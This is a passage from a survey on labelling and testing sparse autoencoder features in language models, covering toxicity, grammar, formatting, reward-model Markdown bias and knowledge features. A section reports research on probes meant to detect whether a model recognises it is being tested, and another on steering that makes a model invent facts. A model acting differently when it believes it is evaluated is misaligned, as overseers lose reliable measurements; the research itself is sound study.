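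Leask and colleagues also found features that combined several concepts. They trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first, and it split a feature for Einstein into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Combining concepts makes activations sparser because one active feature replaces several. Narrower features are therefore not necessarily more basic, and a larger autoencoder doesn't bring researchers closer to a single correct list of features. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and using whichever suits the task.

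The absence of a feature is equally hard to interpret. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in the largest autoencoder. Among chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, they found that an autoencoder usually has a feature for a concept if the concept's frequency is above roughly one divided by the number of features in use. With 12 million in use, that is about once in 12 million tokens. A combination of features may still represent a rarer concept. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

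### Toxicity features as a classifier

A concept spread over several features can still be easy to detect, as the toxicity classifier in *Qwen-Scope* shows. The Qwen Team used texts in 13 languages, with 4,000 per language for choosing features and 1,000 for testing, half of them toxic in each case. They scored each feature by how much more often it was active on toxic texts than on clean ones:

$$\Delta = P(\text{active} \mid \text{toxic}) - P(\text{active} \mid \text{clean})$$

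The classifier uses between one and ten of the highest-scoring features in a layer and marks a text as toxic if any of them is active at any token. It needs no further training, and nobody has to label the features first.

In English, the best layer gave an F1 score above 0.90 for both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged texts that are toxic, and recall, the share of toxic texts that the classifier flags. For example, a classifier that caught 450 of 500 toxic texts and wrongly flagged 50 clean ones would score 0.90. Flagging everything would score 0.67, so 0.90 is good but less impressive than it may sound. Choosing the layer by its test score could inflate the result, but probably only slightly, because the layer with the highest $\Delta$, which the researchers could identify before testing, was usually the best or close to it.

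The classifier needed only a few features and a small amount of data. It kept about 99% of its performance with only 10% of the texts for choosing features. But the experiment didn't compare it with a linear probe or a list of insults. Ordinary probes did well in the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, so the main advantage of this classifier may be that a person can trace each decision to a particular feature and token.

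Testing the features in other languages helps to show whether they follow meaning. Features chosen on English texts worked well in Russian and French, less well in Arabic and Chinese, and worst in Amharic. Features that detected only English insults would probably not have worked well in Russian, so some of the chosen features are probably more general. The weaker results could mean that the features are partly tied to particular languages, or that the model handles Amharic poorly. Results were better and more consistent in the larger model, which fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first.

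### Mislabelled emotion features

Choosing features by contrast is riskier when the aim is to name them. Presa and Oliveira (2026), in *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, wrote 60 short scenes, five for each of twelve emotions, and looked for features in Llama 3.1 8B that stood out on one emotion's scenes. They then checked which tokens each feature promotes:

| Emotion in the scenes | Tokens the top feature promotes |
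|---|---|
| Boredom | "wait", "waiting", "patience" |
| Excitement | "festival", "concert", "music", "camping" |
| Confusion | "street", "city", "sidewalk" |

The features seem to have corresponded to the settings of the scenes. Bored characters often wait and excited ones go to festivals, so five scenes per emotion were too few to separate the feeling from the situation. Steering with the supposed confusion feature produced scenes of people lost in a city. A panel of five language models had to choose one of the twelve emotions for each text and never chose confusion. Presa and Oliveira had at first concluded that Llama's training prevented it from expressing confusion.

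They then searched all 131,072 features by the tokens each promotes, and found one that promotes "clarify", "misconception" and "confusion". The panel classified all three texts steered with this feature as confusion, but it also classified six of seven texts steered with a randomly chosen feature that way. The random feature's texts were incoherent, and the panel apparently treated incoherence as confusion. The tokens that the new feature promotes are therefore better evidence for its label than the panel's verdicts are.

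The same problem may affect another of their findings. When the model was steered with a feature for aesthetic appreciation, the panel classified all three texts as aesthetic at a strength of 8, but all three as confusion at 14. Presa and Oliveira suggest that the two emotions are neighbours inside the model, but the stronger steering may just have made the text incoherent.

A feature's promoted tokens can also be a poor guide to its effect on steered text. One feature promotes "comedy" and "comedian", and a judge model gave it the top rating for amusement, but two of the three texts steered with it were classified as embarrassment. Another feature promotes mostly junk tokens, yet it produced text that the panel classified as sad five times out of five.

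## Syntactic features

Labels for syntactic features can be tested more rigorously than other feature labels because linguists have already annotated the grammar of large amounts of text. In a treebank, a collection of annotated sentences, every word is tagged with its part of speech and often its number, gender and tense. A researcher can therefore check the label "plural noun" by counting how many plural nouns and how many other words activate the feature, but has no comparable annotations for checking "brain sciences" or "uncertainty".

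Grammar also provides minimal pairs, which are sentences that differ in only one property. For example, "The parent near the cars" takes "was", and "The parents near the cars" takes "were". Both have the same topic, so topic can't explain why a feature is active in only one of them, and grammar determines which verb is correct.

Without such a standard, people tend to miss grammar. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), annotators describing features of the small model Pythia-70M often named a topic, such as politics, and overlooked grammatical patterns, such as plural nouns.

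### Parts of speech

In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3-8B on an English treebank with 17 part-of-speech tags. They encoded the model's activations near its last layer with a public autoencoder of 131,072 features. For each tag, they trained a classifier to separate words with that tag from all other words, and ranked the features by their weight in the classifier. They then counted how many of the top-ranked features it took for 95% of the words with that tag to activate at least one.

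| Part of speech | Type of class | Approximate number of features |
|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | Open | 81 |
| Adverbs | Open | 72 |
| Verbs | Open | 52 |
| Nouns | Open | 34 |
| Pronouns | Closed | 20 |
| Prepositions | Closed | 16 |
| Determiners ("the", "a") | Closed | 11 |
| Coordinating conjunctions ("and", "or") | Closed | 4 |

Open word classes, unlike closed ones, often gain new words. No tag in the table corresponds to a single feature. Together, the groups for all 17 tags contain 498 different features, and a classifier that uses only those features labels 87–89% of words correctly, about the same as one that uses every feature.

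The small feature counts for closed classes are weak evidence that the model has a compact representation of a class such as conjunctions. English has only a few coordinating conjunctions, so one feature per word would nearly be enough. Bondielli and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to how many different words each class contains. The pattern also depends on the layer. At layer 2, nouns needed only 12 features and prepositions needed 71.

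To test whether the classifiers had just memorised words, the researchers gave every word a random tag, so that "of" might count as a verb wherever it appeared, and retrained the classifiers. Memorisation would work equally well with random tags, but accuracy fell from 88% to 54%. They conclude that word identity plays a minor role.

Another comparison suggests the opposite. A classifier that read only the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the model's first layer, also scored 88%. The embedding of "drink" is the same whether the word is a noun or a verb, so this classifier had no access to context. It could still do well because similar words have similar embeddings, and a random-tag test doesn't rule this out. The two classifiers may make different mistakes, but their equal accuracy is no evidence that the features add grammatical context beyond what the word alone provides. A classifier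 trained on the raw residual stream at the same late layer reached 92%.

The groups also overlap. In held-out text, an average of about 2.8 of the 17 groups have an active feature on a noun, and about 10 do on an interjection. Some features in the groups do not track parts of speech. In "I saw the cute cat", several features were active on the pronoun "I", but when the researchers put "1." at the start of the sentence, these features became active on the number instead. They had been responding to the first token of the text, which was a pronoun in many of the test sentences.

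### Grammar shared across languages

A feature that responds to grammar rather than particular words should also activate in other languages. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler et al., 2025) tested this with 23 languages in Llama-3-8B, which was trained mostly on English, and Aya-23-8B, which was designed for all 23.

For each language and each grammatical concept, such as past tense or feminine gender, researchers trained a linear probe on the model's middle layer to detect whether a sentence contained the concept. They then used attribution, a gradient-based estimate of how much each feature affects the probe's output, and kept the 32 most influential features. The overlap between languages was as high as 50% for some concepts. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender. Llama shared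 about as many features across languages as Aya did, so a model doesn't seem to need training data balanced across languages to develop shared features.

In Llama, ablating every feature that was influential in at least two languages lowered the probes' average accuracy to 61%. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64%, so this quarter accounts for most of the drop. These results show that the probes' accuracy depends on the features, but they don't show that the model's own performance does.

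Brinkmann and colleagues chose one feature per concept by hand and set it to a multiple of its highest natural activation while Llama translated between English, French, German and Turkish. They then used probes to check whether the translation had changed, for instance from present to past tense. Changing one feature was often enough, though for some concepts it often failed. The outputs of the probes for other concepts rarely changed. The researchers had to tune the strength for each concept and language, and the model sometimes wrote nonsense.

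In one study, features with a large effect on a probe didn't always affect what the model wrote. AxBench similarly found that a method that detects a concept well may not steer the model well with it.

A label may also be too narrow, even if the feature is multilingual. Different grammatical concepts shared 14% of their multilingual features on average, but masculine gender and singular number shared 41%. This makes sense because a word like the French "il" is both masculine and singular. Someone who checked such a feature only against gender tags could easily label it "masculine" and miss its connection with number.

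### Subject–verb agreement step by step

Marks and colleagues introduced a method for tracing a grammatical rule through a whole model, and later studies of agreement build on that method. They trained autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer of Pythia-70M and on what each layer adds to it. One of their test sentences begins "The athlete that the managers like", and the next word should be "does", to agree with "athlete". A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun, "managers", would wrongly choose "do".

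To find the features that matter, they compared this sentence with "The athletes that the managers like". They gave one feature the value it has in the plural sentence, left the rest of the singular sentence alone, and measured the change in the model's preference:

$$m = \ln P(\text{do}) - \ln P(\text{does})$$

Suppose "does" has a probability of 0.20 and "do" has 0.02, so $m$ is −2.30. If altering the feature changes these probabilities to 0.10 and 0.05, $m$ rises to −0.69. The feature's indirect effect is the difference, 1.61. Running the model separately for every feature would take too long, so the researchers estimated these effects from gradients averaged over ten points between the feature's two values.

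The features with large effects form a circuit, meaning a connected set of parts that together produce a behavior. In this sentence, it works as follows:

1. At "athlete", features register that the subject is singular. Some of this information promotes singular verbs directly.
2. At "that", other features register the start of a clause describing the subject.
3. At "like", the last word of the clause, attention copies in the subject's number from earlier in the sentence.
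4. Features at "like" then promote "does" over "do".

The circuit for "The secretaries near the cars" shares over 85% of its features with the circuit for a noun followed by a clause, although "near the cars" is a prepositional phrase. Many of the features that mark the start of the description are also the same. The model therefore handles the two constructions in nearly the same way, but a feature label based on examples of only one would not show this.

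Across four types of sentence, circuits with fewer than 100 parts explained most of the model's performance on average, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half. The labelled circuit above is less complete. It was limited to 86 parts to keep the number of labels manageable, and these preserved 21% of the performance when everything else was held at its average value. A few of the parts are reconstruction errors, which have no label.

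### A causal definition of "plural"

Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, reused many of these sentences to ask what makes a feature mean "plural". They define a feature's meaning by its place in the causal chain from prompt to output. A feature means "plural" only if changing the subject from singular to plural changes the feature, and changing the feature changes the verb.

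For the link from the prompt to the feature, they required a feature's activations on singular and plural sentences to overlap very little. For the link from the feature to the verb, they measured the model's preference for singular verbs, $B$, over 367 pairs such as "says" and "say". A single pair could mislead, since a feature that affects "is" and "are" may have more to do with phrases like "is running" than with number. They then gave the feature in a plural sentence the value it has in the matching singular one:

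$$\text{strength} = \frac{B_{\text{swapped}} - B_{\text{plural}}}{B_{\text{singular}} - B_{\text{plural}}}$$

If $B$ is −2 for the plural sentence and 2 for the singular one, and the swap raises the plural sentence's value to 0.24, the strength is 0.56. That one feature has moved the model 56% of the way to treating the subject as singular. The same calculation works in the opposite direction.

They applied this test to three models, using features of the token embeddings. These are the results for sentences like "The dogs that the cat sees":

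| Model | Features that passed | Strongest feature, plural to singular | Strongest feature, singular to plural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 8 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3 | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 0.46 | 0.69 |

All of these features are more active on plural nouns. Across all the sentence types, only one embedding feature that passed was more active on singular nouns, and it was in Llama. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that the models mark plural nouns and treat singular as the default. This would also explain why removing a plural feature usually has a larger effect than adding one, although Llama's strongest feature is an exception.

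Steering a feature can suggest the wrong role for it unless researchers also check when it activates in ordinary use. Increasing the activation of one late-layer feature in Pythia-70M at the end of "The dogs that the cat sees" strongly promoted plural verbs. That result alone would suggest that the model uses the feature to make the verb agree with "dogs". But without steering, the feature's activation at that point tracked whether "cat", the noun inside the clause, was singular or plural.

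Sparse autoencoders don't explain how attention finds the right noun. Solinsky and Pakhomov trained autoencoders on the vectors that determine where attention is directed, then ablated the features one at a time for an important attention head. Ablation more than halved the head's effect on agreement for about 11% of the features, but also for about 12% of random directions.

### Word lists with grammatical effects

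Each embedding feature in this study responds to a fixed list of words, because an embedding depends only on the token. The lists also have topics. In Pythia-70M, one plural feature is strongest on people and organisations ("women", "voters", "companies"), another on objects ("lamps", "trucks") and a third on art and religion ("poems", "saints"). An annotator could easily miss that all three are about plurals, but in the relative-clause sentences, swapping any one of them moved the verb preference slightly more than halfway from plural to singular.

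A feature that responds to a list of words can therefore still affect grammar elsewhere in a sentence. For the feature that activates most strongly on "people", "plural noun" is too broad a description of what activates it, but a good description of how it affects a verb several words later. A feature can fairly be called just a word list if its activity depends on the token alone and its effects are limited to that word or its usual neighbours. Many of the single-token features that Cho and colleagues ablated may fit this description, although their tests concentrated on each feature's own word. Bondielli and colleagues didn't intervene on their part-of-speech features, so it is unknown how many of those fit it.

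Later layers contain features that a list of words can't describe. One feature in Pythia-70M promotes plural verbs. In phrases like "The birds that he's out in the woods looking for", it is active on every word of the relative clause if the main subject is plural, so its activity depends on an earlier noun rather than on the current word.

This feature also helps explain a mistake. After "The lawyers that the minister", the next verb should agree with "minister", but the feature is still active because "lawyers" is plural, and it pushes the model towards a plural verb. When Solinsky and Pakhomov removed the feature at the last word of such sentences, the model's preference for singular verbs increased. This supports a grammatical label more strongly than correct answers alone would, because the feature also accounts for the errors.

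### Why so many features follow single words

*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* argues that ordinary training favours local features, which depend mainly on the current token. The loss described at the start treats every token separately, so shuffling the tokens after the language model has processed them would make no difference. The loss therefore doesn't reward a feature for staying active throughout a passage about, for example, plant biology. This could help explain the many separate features for "the" mentioned earlier, although some of those may also differ by topic, like the ones Bricken and colleagues found.

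The paper's alternative design reserves 20% of the features for information that should last. These high-level features have to reconstruct the model's activity as well as they can on their own, while the remaining 80% fill in what is missing. An extra loss term compares the high-level activations at a token, $z_t$, with those at the previous token of the same text and of other texts in the training batch:

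$$L_i = -\ln \frac{e^{s(z_t^i,\, z_{t-1}^i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(z_t^i,\, z_{t-1}^j)}}$$

Here $i$ is the text, $j$ runs over all the texts in the batch, and $s$ is cosine similarity. In a batch of three texts, if the similarity is 0.9 with the same text and 0.1 with each of the others, the loss is 0.64. If all three similarities are equal, it is 1.10. Keeping the features constant would make all the similarities equal, so the autoencoder can't minimize this term that way. The full loss also includes the same comparison in the other direction.

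The researchers tested the design on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, using exam questions. Linear probes on its features were clearly better than probes on features from ordinary autoencoders at identifying a question's subject and which question a token came from, and about as good at identifying parts of speech. Reconstruction and label scores hardly changed. One of the ordinary autoencoders had the same 20:80 division but lacked the extra term, so the division alone doesn't explain the improvement.

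However, the design doesn't cleanly separate meaning from grammar. Probes could identify parts of speech about equally well from either group of features. This isn't very surprising, because the high-level features still have to reconstruct each token's vector, which contains grammatical information.

Small changes to the extra term shift the balance further. Comparing each token with a randomly chosen earlier token, instead of the one just before it, raised accuracy at identifying which question a token came from by 11 percentage points and lowered accuracy on parts of speech by 10.

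## Formatting features

A formatting feature responds to a text's layout, markup or encoding, or to a position in the text, rather than to its content. It should stop activating when someone removes the markup from an answer but keeps the words, and remain active when the words change but the layout doesn't. These tests show only that the feature detects a format, not that it helps the model produce one.

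### Base64 strings

In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, the base64 features both activate on base64 strings and raise the probability of more base64. This is expected because the model has no later layers, so its features can only be used to predict the next token.

The main base64 feature covers less than its name suggests. Bricken and colleagues compared it with an automatic test that models base64 as random strings of the permitted characters. The correlation was only 0.38, while the DNA feature's correlation with its own test was 0.8. They attribute the low correlation mostly to the base64 test, which also accepts hexadecimal strings (digits and the letters A to F), although those have a separate feature.

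The single base64 feature split into three, one of which responds to strings that encode readable text. This feature seemed at first to follow no rule, but its strong response to "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces, gave a clue to the pattern. The model probably doesn't need to decode the strings, since common pieces of text repeatedly produce the same base64 tokens. The feature isn't purely about format, because it depends partly on what the string encodes.

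### Deciding when to break a line

In a larger model, different features can detect and produce a format. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text of fixed width, such as court rulings. They used a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once. In their main example, lines can have up to 50 characters, and the current line has reached 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line. The main steps are as follows:

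1. Ten character-count features each cover a range of positions, such as 35–55 characters since the last line break.
2. Line-width features, active on the line breaks themselves, register how long the previous line was.
3. Attention compares the two, and boundary features become active when the line is nearly full, whatever the next word is.
4. Break-predictor features become active only if the next word won't fit. They make a line break more likely and "aluminum" less likely. Break-suppressor features do the opposite when the word only just fits.

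A label such as "end of line" could describe either the boundary features, which detect the end of the line, or the break predictors, which help produce the line break.

To test the character count, the researchers intervened on the six dimensions that hold most of it, rather than on single features. Removing these dimensions hurt the model's predictions substantially only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the model's count with the average activity for a different count changed whether it broke the line. These results show that Haiku uses the count. The evidence that the break predictors promote line breaks comes from a computed map of how features influence one another, not from these interventions.

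The model's character count can also be wrong. Some of the attention heads that attend to the last line break also attend to "@@", a marker used in listings of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the example disrupted the prediction of a line break, even though the line's length stayed the same. Most of the 180 two-character sequences tested had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive ones mostly came from code. A character-count feature may therefore track the model's estimate of its position rather than its true position.

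These features were hard to label. Dozens of them seemed to be vaguely about line breaks, and the researchers could tell them apart only by testing them on text wrapped at known widths. They were still useful for discovery. The team had first tried probes and interventions without them, and made little progress because they didn't know which quantities to look for.

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reports similar features in open models. One in Llama-3.1-8B is most active about 62 characters after a line break, and one in Gemma 2 9B after about 69. Unlike the dense position features described earlier, many of these are active only in part of the line. Their automatic labels often only partly matched this behaviour. The ability to predict line breaks seems to depend more on training data than on model size. GPT-2 XL predicted 19.7% correctly, while the much smaller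 Pythia-410M predicted 63.8%.

### Lists and JSON

Features for other layouts have less evidence. *Less is Enough* (2026) lists one that activates on phrases announcing a list, such as "performs the following", and another that activates on recipe ingredients with quantities. The description of the first feature includes a claim about output, that the chatbot should enumerate steps, but this claim is based on the text that activates the feature.

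*A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) compares the chat version of Gemma 2 9B with and without an instruction to answer in JSON, a notation for structured data. Three features were among the five most active only when the instruction was present, and all three are associated with JSON or code syntax. They could be responding to the instruction, detecting JSON or helping to write it, and the comparison doesn't show which.

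### Markdown and reward models

Markdown marks bold text with `**` and headings with `##`. Reward models, which score answers so that developers can train chat models to write better ones, tend to give higher scores to answers that use Markdown. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this bias by ablating Markdown features instead of retraining the reward models.

They had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers in Markdown, covering code, mathematics, reasoning and general chat, and then delete the markup without changing any words. For each pair, they averaged every feature's activation over the tokens of each version and took the difference. They then scored each feature:

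$$\text{score}_j = \frac{\bar{\mu}_j}{\bar{\sigma}_j + \epsilon}$$

Here $\bar{\mu}_j$ is the strength, or average difference, for feature $j$, and $\bar{\sigma}_j$ is the variation in that difference between pairs. Both are rescaled to between 0 and 1, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A feature with a strength of 0.6 and a variation of 0.2 scores about 3, while one with 0.8 for both scores about 1. Features that respond to Markdown consistently therefore tend to score higher than ones that respond strongly but only in some answers.

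Sun, Yu and colleagues used Llama Scope autoencoders on six reward models built from Llama-3.1-8B. They searched only layers 0 to 9, because the autoencoders were trained on the base model and reconstructed later layers of the reward models badly. Most of the 100 highest-scoring features were in layers 1 to 3. They conclude that models encode formatting in early layers, but their search couldn't have found a feature for planning a list in layer 20. The method also favours features that respond to the markup tokens themselves, because the plain versions lack those tokens.

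The automatic labels for these features often name the surrounding subject and miss the markup:

| Layer | Automatic label, in short | What the top examples share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Formatting elements or emphasis | `**` in any context |
| 1 | Software installation and usage | Headings and code blocks |
| 3 | Key features of items or concepts | `**` around bold text |
| 3 | Data structures and functions in programming | Markers for bold and italics |

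Someone who sorted these features by label would probably count three of the four as semantic.

For the main test, the researchers zeroed the ten highest-scoring features and used RM-Bench, a benchmark in which a reward model has to prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one. In its easy cases the correct answer has the better formatting, in its hard cases the incorrect answer does, and in its normal cases the formatting is the same. These are the average accuracies of the six reward models:

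| Method | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 88.1% | 74.2% | 46.2% | 69.5% |
| Ten features zeroed | 83.0% | 73.1% | 53.5% | 69.9% |
| Average Markdown difference subtracted | 41.7% | 52.1% | 60.8% | 51.5% |

Zeroing the features made the reward models less biased but barely more accurate overall. The accuracy gap between easy and hard cases shrank from about 42 points to 29.5, so most of the bias remained. Some of the remaining bias may come from other aspects of style, such as length. In a reward model based on Gemma 2 2B, accuracy rose by 5.7 points on hard cases and hardly changed on normal ones.

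The subtraction method in the last row is difference in means again, and Sun, Yu and colleagues take its failure as evidence that sparse features are necessary. But they used a strong version of the method, subtracting the full difference from every answer, including plain ones. In two of the reward models, this reversed the bias, with about 20% accuracy on easy cases and 81% on hard ones. Subtracting less might have worked better, although normal accuracy also fell close to the 50% expected from guessing.

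There was no control with ten random features, so the study didn't directly test whether the gain came from replacing the model's activity with an imperfect reconstruction. When the features were chosen using fewer pairs (50), only three of the ten were the same as before, and hard accuracy in one reward model rose by 0.8 points instead of 9.2. This indirect evidence suggests that the reconstruction alone doesn't explain the gain.

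Features chosen on one reward model also reduced the bias in others, but they sometimes greatly reduced accuracy on easier cases. In the Tulu reward model, hard accuracy rose by 28.4 points, while easy accuracy fell from 91.9% to 54.2% and normal accuracy fell by about 10 points.

In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) left two Gemma 2 chat models unchanged and trained a small network to raise or lower features at one layer, so that the models would favour the preferred answer in each pair of answers. The network increased the share of active features that concerned style, such as Markdown, lists and punctuation, and reduced the share that concerned honesty, safety or ethics. In the smaller model, cancelling the network's changes to style features raised the training loss from 2.58 to 5.12, while cancelling its changes to honesty, safety and ethics features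 raised it only to 2.63.

This doesn't show that ordinary preference training works the same way. The add-on badly damaged the models' writing, cutting the larger model's win rate against reference answers from 34.7% to 0.2%. The researchers also sorted features by their labels, so they may have missed formatting features with labels like "software installation".

### Style and format in AI-text detectors

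Format can also help identify who wrote a text. *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kuznetsov, Kushnareva et al., 2025) uses features from Gemma 2 2B to study how AI text differs from human text. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall et al., 2026) presents detectors that use only features whose labels predict their activations well, so that a person can see the reasons for a verdict.

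On academic peer reviews, the detectors were almost perfect. These are some of the features that influenced one of them most:

| Feature label, in short | Points towards | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double colons after bold Markdown headings | GPT-4o | 11 | 54,293 |
| Numbered items in parentheses, such as "(1)" | Llama | 21 | 27,425 |
| "I" at the start of a sentence | Human | 78,205 | 10,209 |
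| "Seem" or "seems" when giving an opinion | Human | 59,993 | 1,133 |

The strongest signs of human writing involved style more often than layout, though one was a closing parenthesis followed by a full stop.

Dugan and colleagues see the near-perfect scores as a warning that the dataset contains shortcuts. They don't think every formatting cue should be excluded, because a quirk that a model shows in all contexts is evidence of its authorship. The double colons have not met that standard, since they were counted in only one kind of document. A person who happened to use the same template could be wrongly accused.

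The researchers tested the labels by having Gemini rewrite documents to remove one labelled property at a time. The resulting change in the detector's output correlated with the feature's importance at 0.69–0.81 on peer reviews and 0.36–0.62 on more varied text. In an informal check, about half of the labels matched their features almost perfectly, and the rest were too broad to some degree.

The cues are also easy to remove once someone knows them. A simple request to make AI text sound more human changed at most 8.7% of verdicts, but three rounds of rewriting using the list of active features changed 60–100%.

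### Layout as a confound

Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that separated ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUROC of 0.82 but was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. In that dataset, AI texts ended more often in a full stop and human texts in a space. An ordinary probe also relied on punctuation, so the problem was in the data rather than the autoencoder.

Contrastive selection can lead to the same mistake when all the examples of a behavior share a layout. Suppose a researcher looking for a feature for weighing options collects 100 answers that weigh options, all bulleted lists, and 100 that don't, all in plain paragraphs. A bullet feature is active on 98 of the lists and 2 of the plain answers, so the difference in activation rate is 0.96. A feature that tracks weighing options is active on 80 and 5 respectively, a difference of 0.75. The bullet feature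 ranks higher, so the researcher labels it "weighing options".

To separate the two, the researcher rewrites every answer in the other layout without changing its content. This gives four groups of 100:

| Feature | Weighs options, bullets | Weighs options, plain | Other, bullets | Other, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullets | 98 | 2 | 98 | 2 |
| Weighing options | 80 | 80 | 5 | 5 |

The bullet feature is now active on 100 of the 200 answers that weigh options and 100 of the 200 that don't, so its difference is zero. The other feature's difference is still 0.75. Comparing bulleted answers with plain ones instead gives a difference of 0.96 for the bullet feature and zero for the other. The SteerRM pairs isolate Markdown in this way.

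Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, found that linear probes meant to detect whether a model recognises a test can respond to the prompt's format instead. Researchers usually train these probes on benchmark questions and ordinary chat requests, which differ in layout as well as purpose. A probe trained this way on the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B classified 98.8% of benchmark questions as tests, but also 94.5% of ordinary requests rewritten in benchmark format. Rewriting requests in an academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to the template rather than formality.

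When Devbunova trained a probe on data that included each purpose in each layout, the probe misclassified only 7.2% of the reformatted requests. However, the conversational test items all came from one dataset of dialogues, and another language model had written all the reformatted requests. The probe may have learned to recognise those sources instead of the prompt's purpose.

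## Uncertainty and knowledge features

Researchers use "uncertainty" for at least four things, and a feature can track one of them without tracking the others:

| What "uncertainty" can mean | How to check for it |
|---|---|
| The text is about doubt | Look for hedges or missing facts in the text |
| The model's answer probabilities are spread out | Calculate the output entropy |
| The model's answer is likely to be wrong | Compare its answers with an answer key |
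| The model says it doesn't know | Count such replies |

High entropy, a wrong answer and a statement of ignorance often don't occur together. For example, a model that gives "Sydney" a probability of 97% as the capital of Australia has low entropy but a wrong answer, and it won't output "I don't know".

On Neuronpedia, GPT-3.5 Turbo labeled a feature from a middle layer of GPT-2 Small "doubt or uncertainty in a text". However, the tokens that the feature promotes most include "consolation", "luck", "avail" and "ado", which often follow words like "no" or "without", as in "to no avail" and "without further ado". The feature may therefore have more to do with negation than with doubt. Either way, the label is only a claim about the feature's input, and neither it nor the promoted tokens are evidence about GPT-2's own uncertainty.

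### Known and unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues looked for features that track what a model can recall. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and had Gemma 2 complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got none right, and discarded the rest.

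Each feature's separation score works like the Qwen Team's toxicity score. It is the share of unknown names that activate the feature at their last token, minus the share of known names that do. The researchers ranked features by their lowest score across the four types of name. Suppose a feature is active on 70% of unknown players and 10% of known ones, but on 40% of unknown songs and 15% of known ones. It scores 0.60 for players but only 0.25 for songs, so it ranks below a feature that scores 0.35 for every type. This ranking favours features that respond to unknown names of all four types over ones that detect, say, only obscure athletes. The researchers also excluded features active on more than 2% of random tokens.

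The features that best separated known from unknown entities were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the separation scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off. The top unknown-entity feature activates on the made-up titles "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", and the top known-entity feature activates on the real titles, "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine".

An unknown-entity feature might only detect odd-looking names, so the researchers also tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-entity features were active more often on these titles, and the known-entity features less often. New songs can have ordinary titles, so odd spelling is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The features could still be responding to any unfamiliar combination of words, which is closely related to a lack of knowledge but not the same.

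### Steering a model to say it doesn't know

The researchers found these features in the base model and then used them to steer the chat model, which had learned to decline some questions it couldn't answer. They put 100 questions about unknown names to Gemma 2 2B and counted refusals by searching for stock phrases about lacking information. Steering with the unknown-entity feature raised the refusal rate to almost 100% and also made the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. Steering with the known-entity feature made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it otherwise declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

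The known-entity and unknown-entity features act partly through later attention heads that copy facts about a name to the end of the question. These heads attend more strongly to known names. Steering with the unknown-entity feature weakened this attention, even for known names, and steering with the known-entity feature strengthened it.

The features had much less influence on the model's answers about its own knowledge. When the researchers asked Gemma 2 2B "Are you sure you know" followed by a name, its answers leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Steering changed these answers only slightly.

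In 2025, Anthropic researchers described a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In their account, "can't answer" features are active by default and "known entity" features suppress them. The model therefore declines to answer unless it recognises the name, and it may invent an answer if it recognises the name but lacks the requested fact. This fits the Wilson Brown result, since turning up a known-entity feature would remove the default refusal.

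### Does the model normally use the feature?

Steering shows that a feature can cause refusals, but not that it does so in ordinary use. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) tested this with the same two features in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B.

They first repeated the steering on 400 questions about unknown names. The share of replies that gave no real answer rose from 33% to 79%. The original scoring method, which searched for stock phrases, would have put the steered share at 92%, so the near-100% figure partly reflects that method. Presumably some replies contained a stock phrase and then answered anyway.

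They then varied the strength. Across 400 new questions, the unknown-entity feature's highest value without steering was about 32, but the published steering pushed it to about 118. Che and Li set the feature to two fixed values at the last token of the name:

| Value of the unknown-entity feature | Replies with no real answer |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 37.0% |
| 15.5, near the top of its usual range | 38.5% |
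| 117.8, as in the published steering | 49.0% |

The 1.5-point rise is too small to distinguish from zero. Even the extreme value raised the rate by only 12 points, compared with 46 when Che and Li steered every token from the name to the end of the prompt. Most of the original effect therefore seems to require both an unnatural value and changes at several tokens.

The known-entity feature failed a similar test. Across 500 pairs of names, Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher when questions used a common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", instead of a rare alias, such as "BFP4F". Copying the entire residual stream vector from the common name to the rare one recovered 10.6 of those points, but copying only the known-entity feature's value lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. The information that helps the model is evidently elsewhere in the vector.

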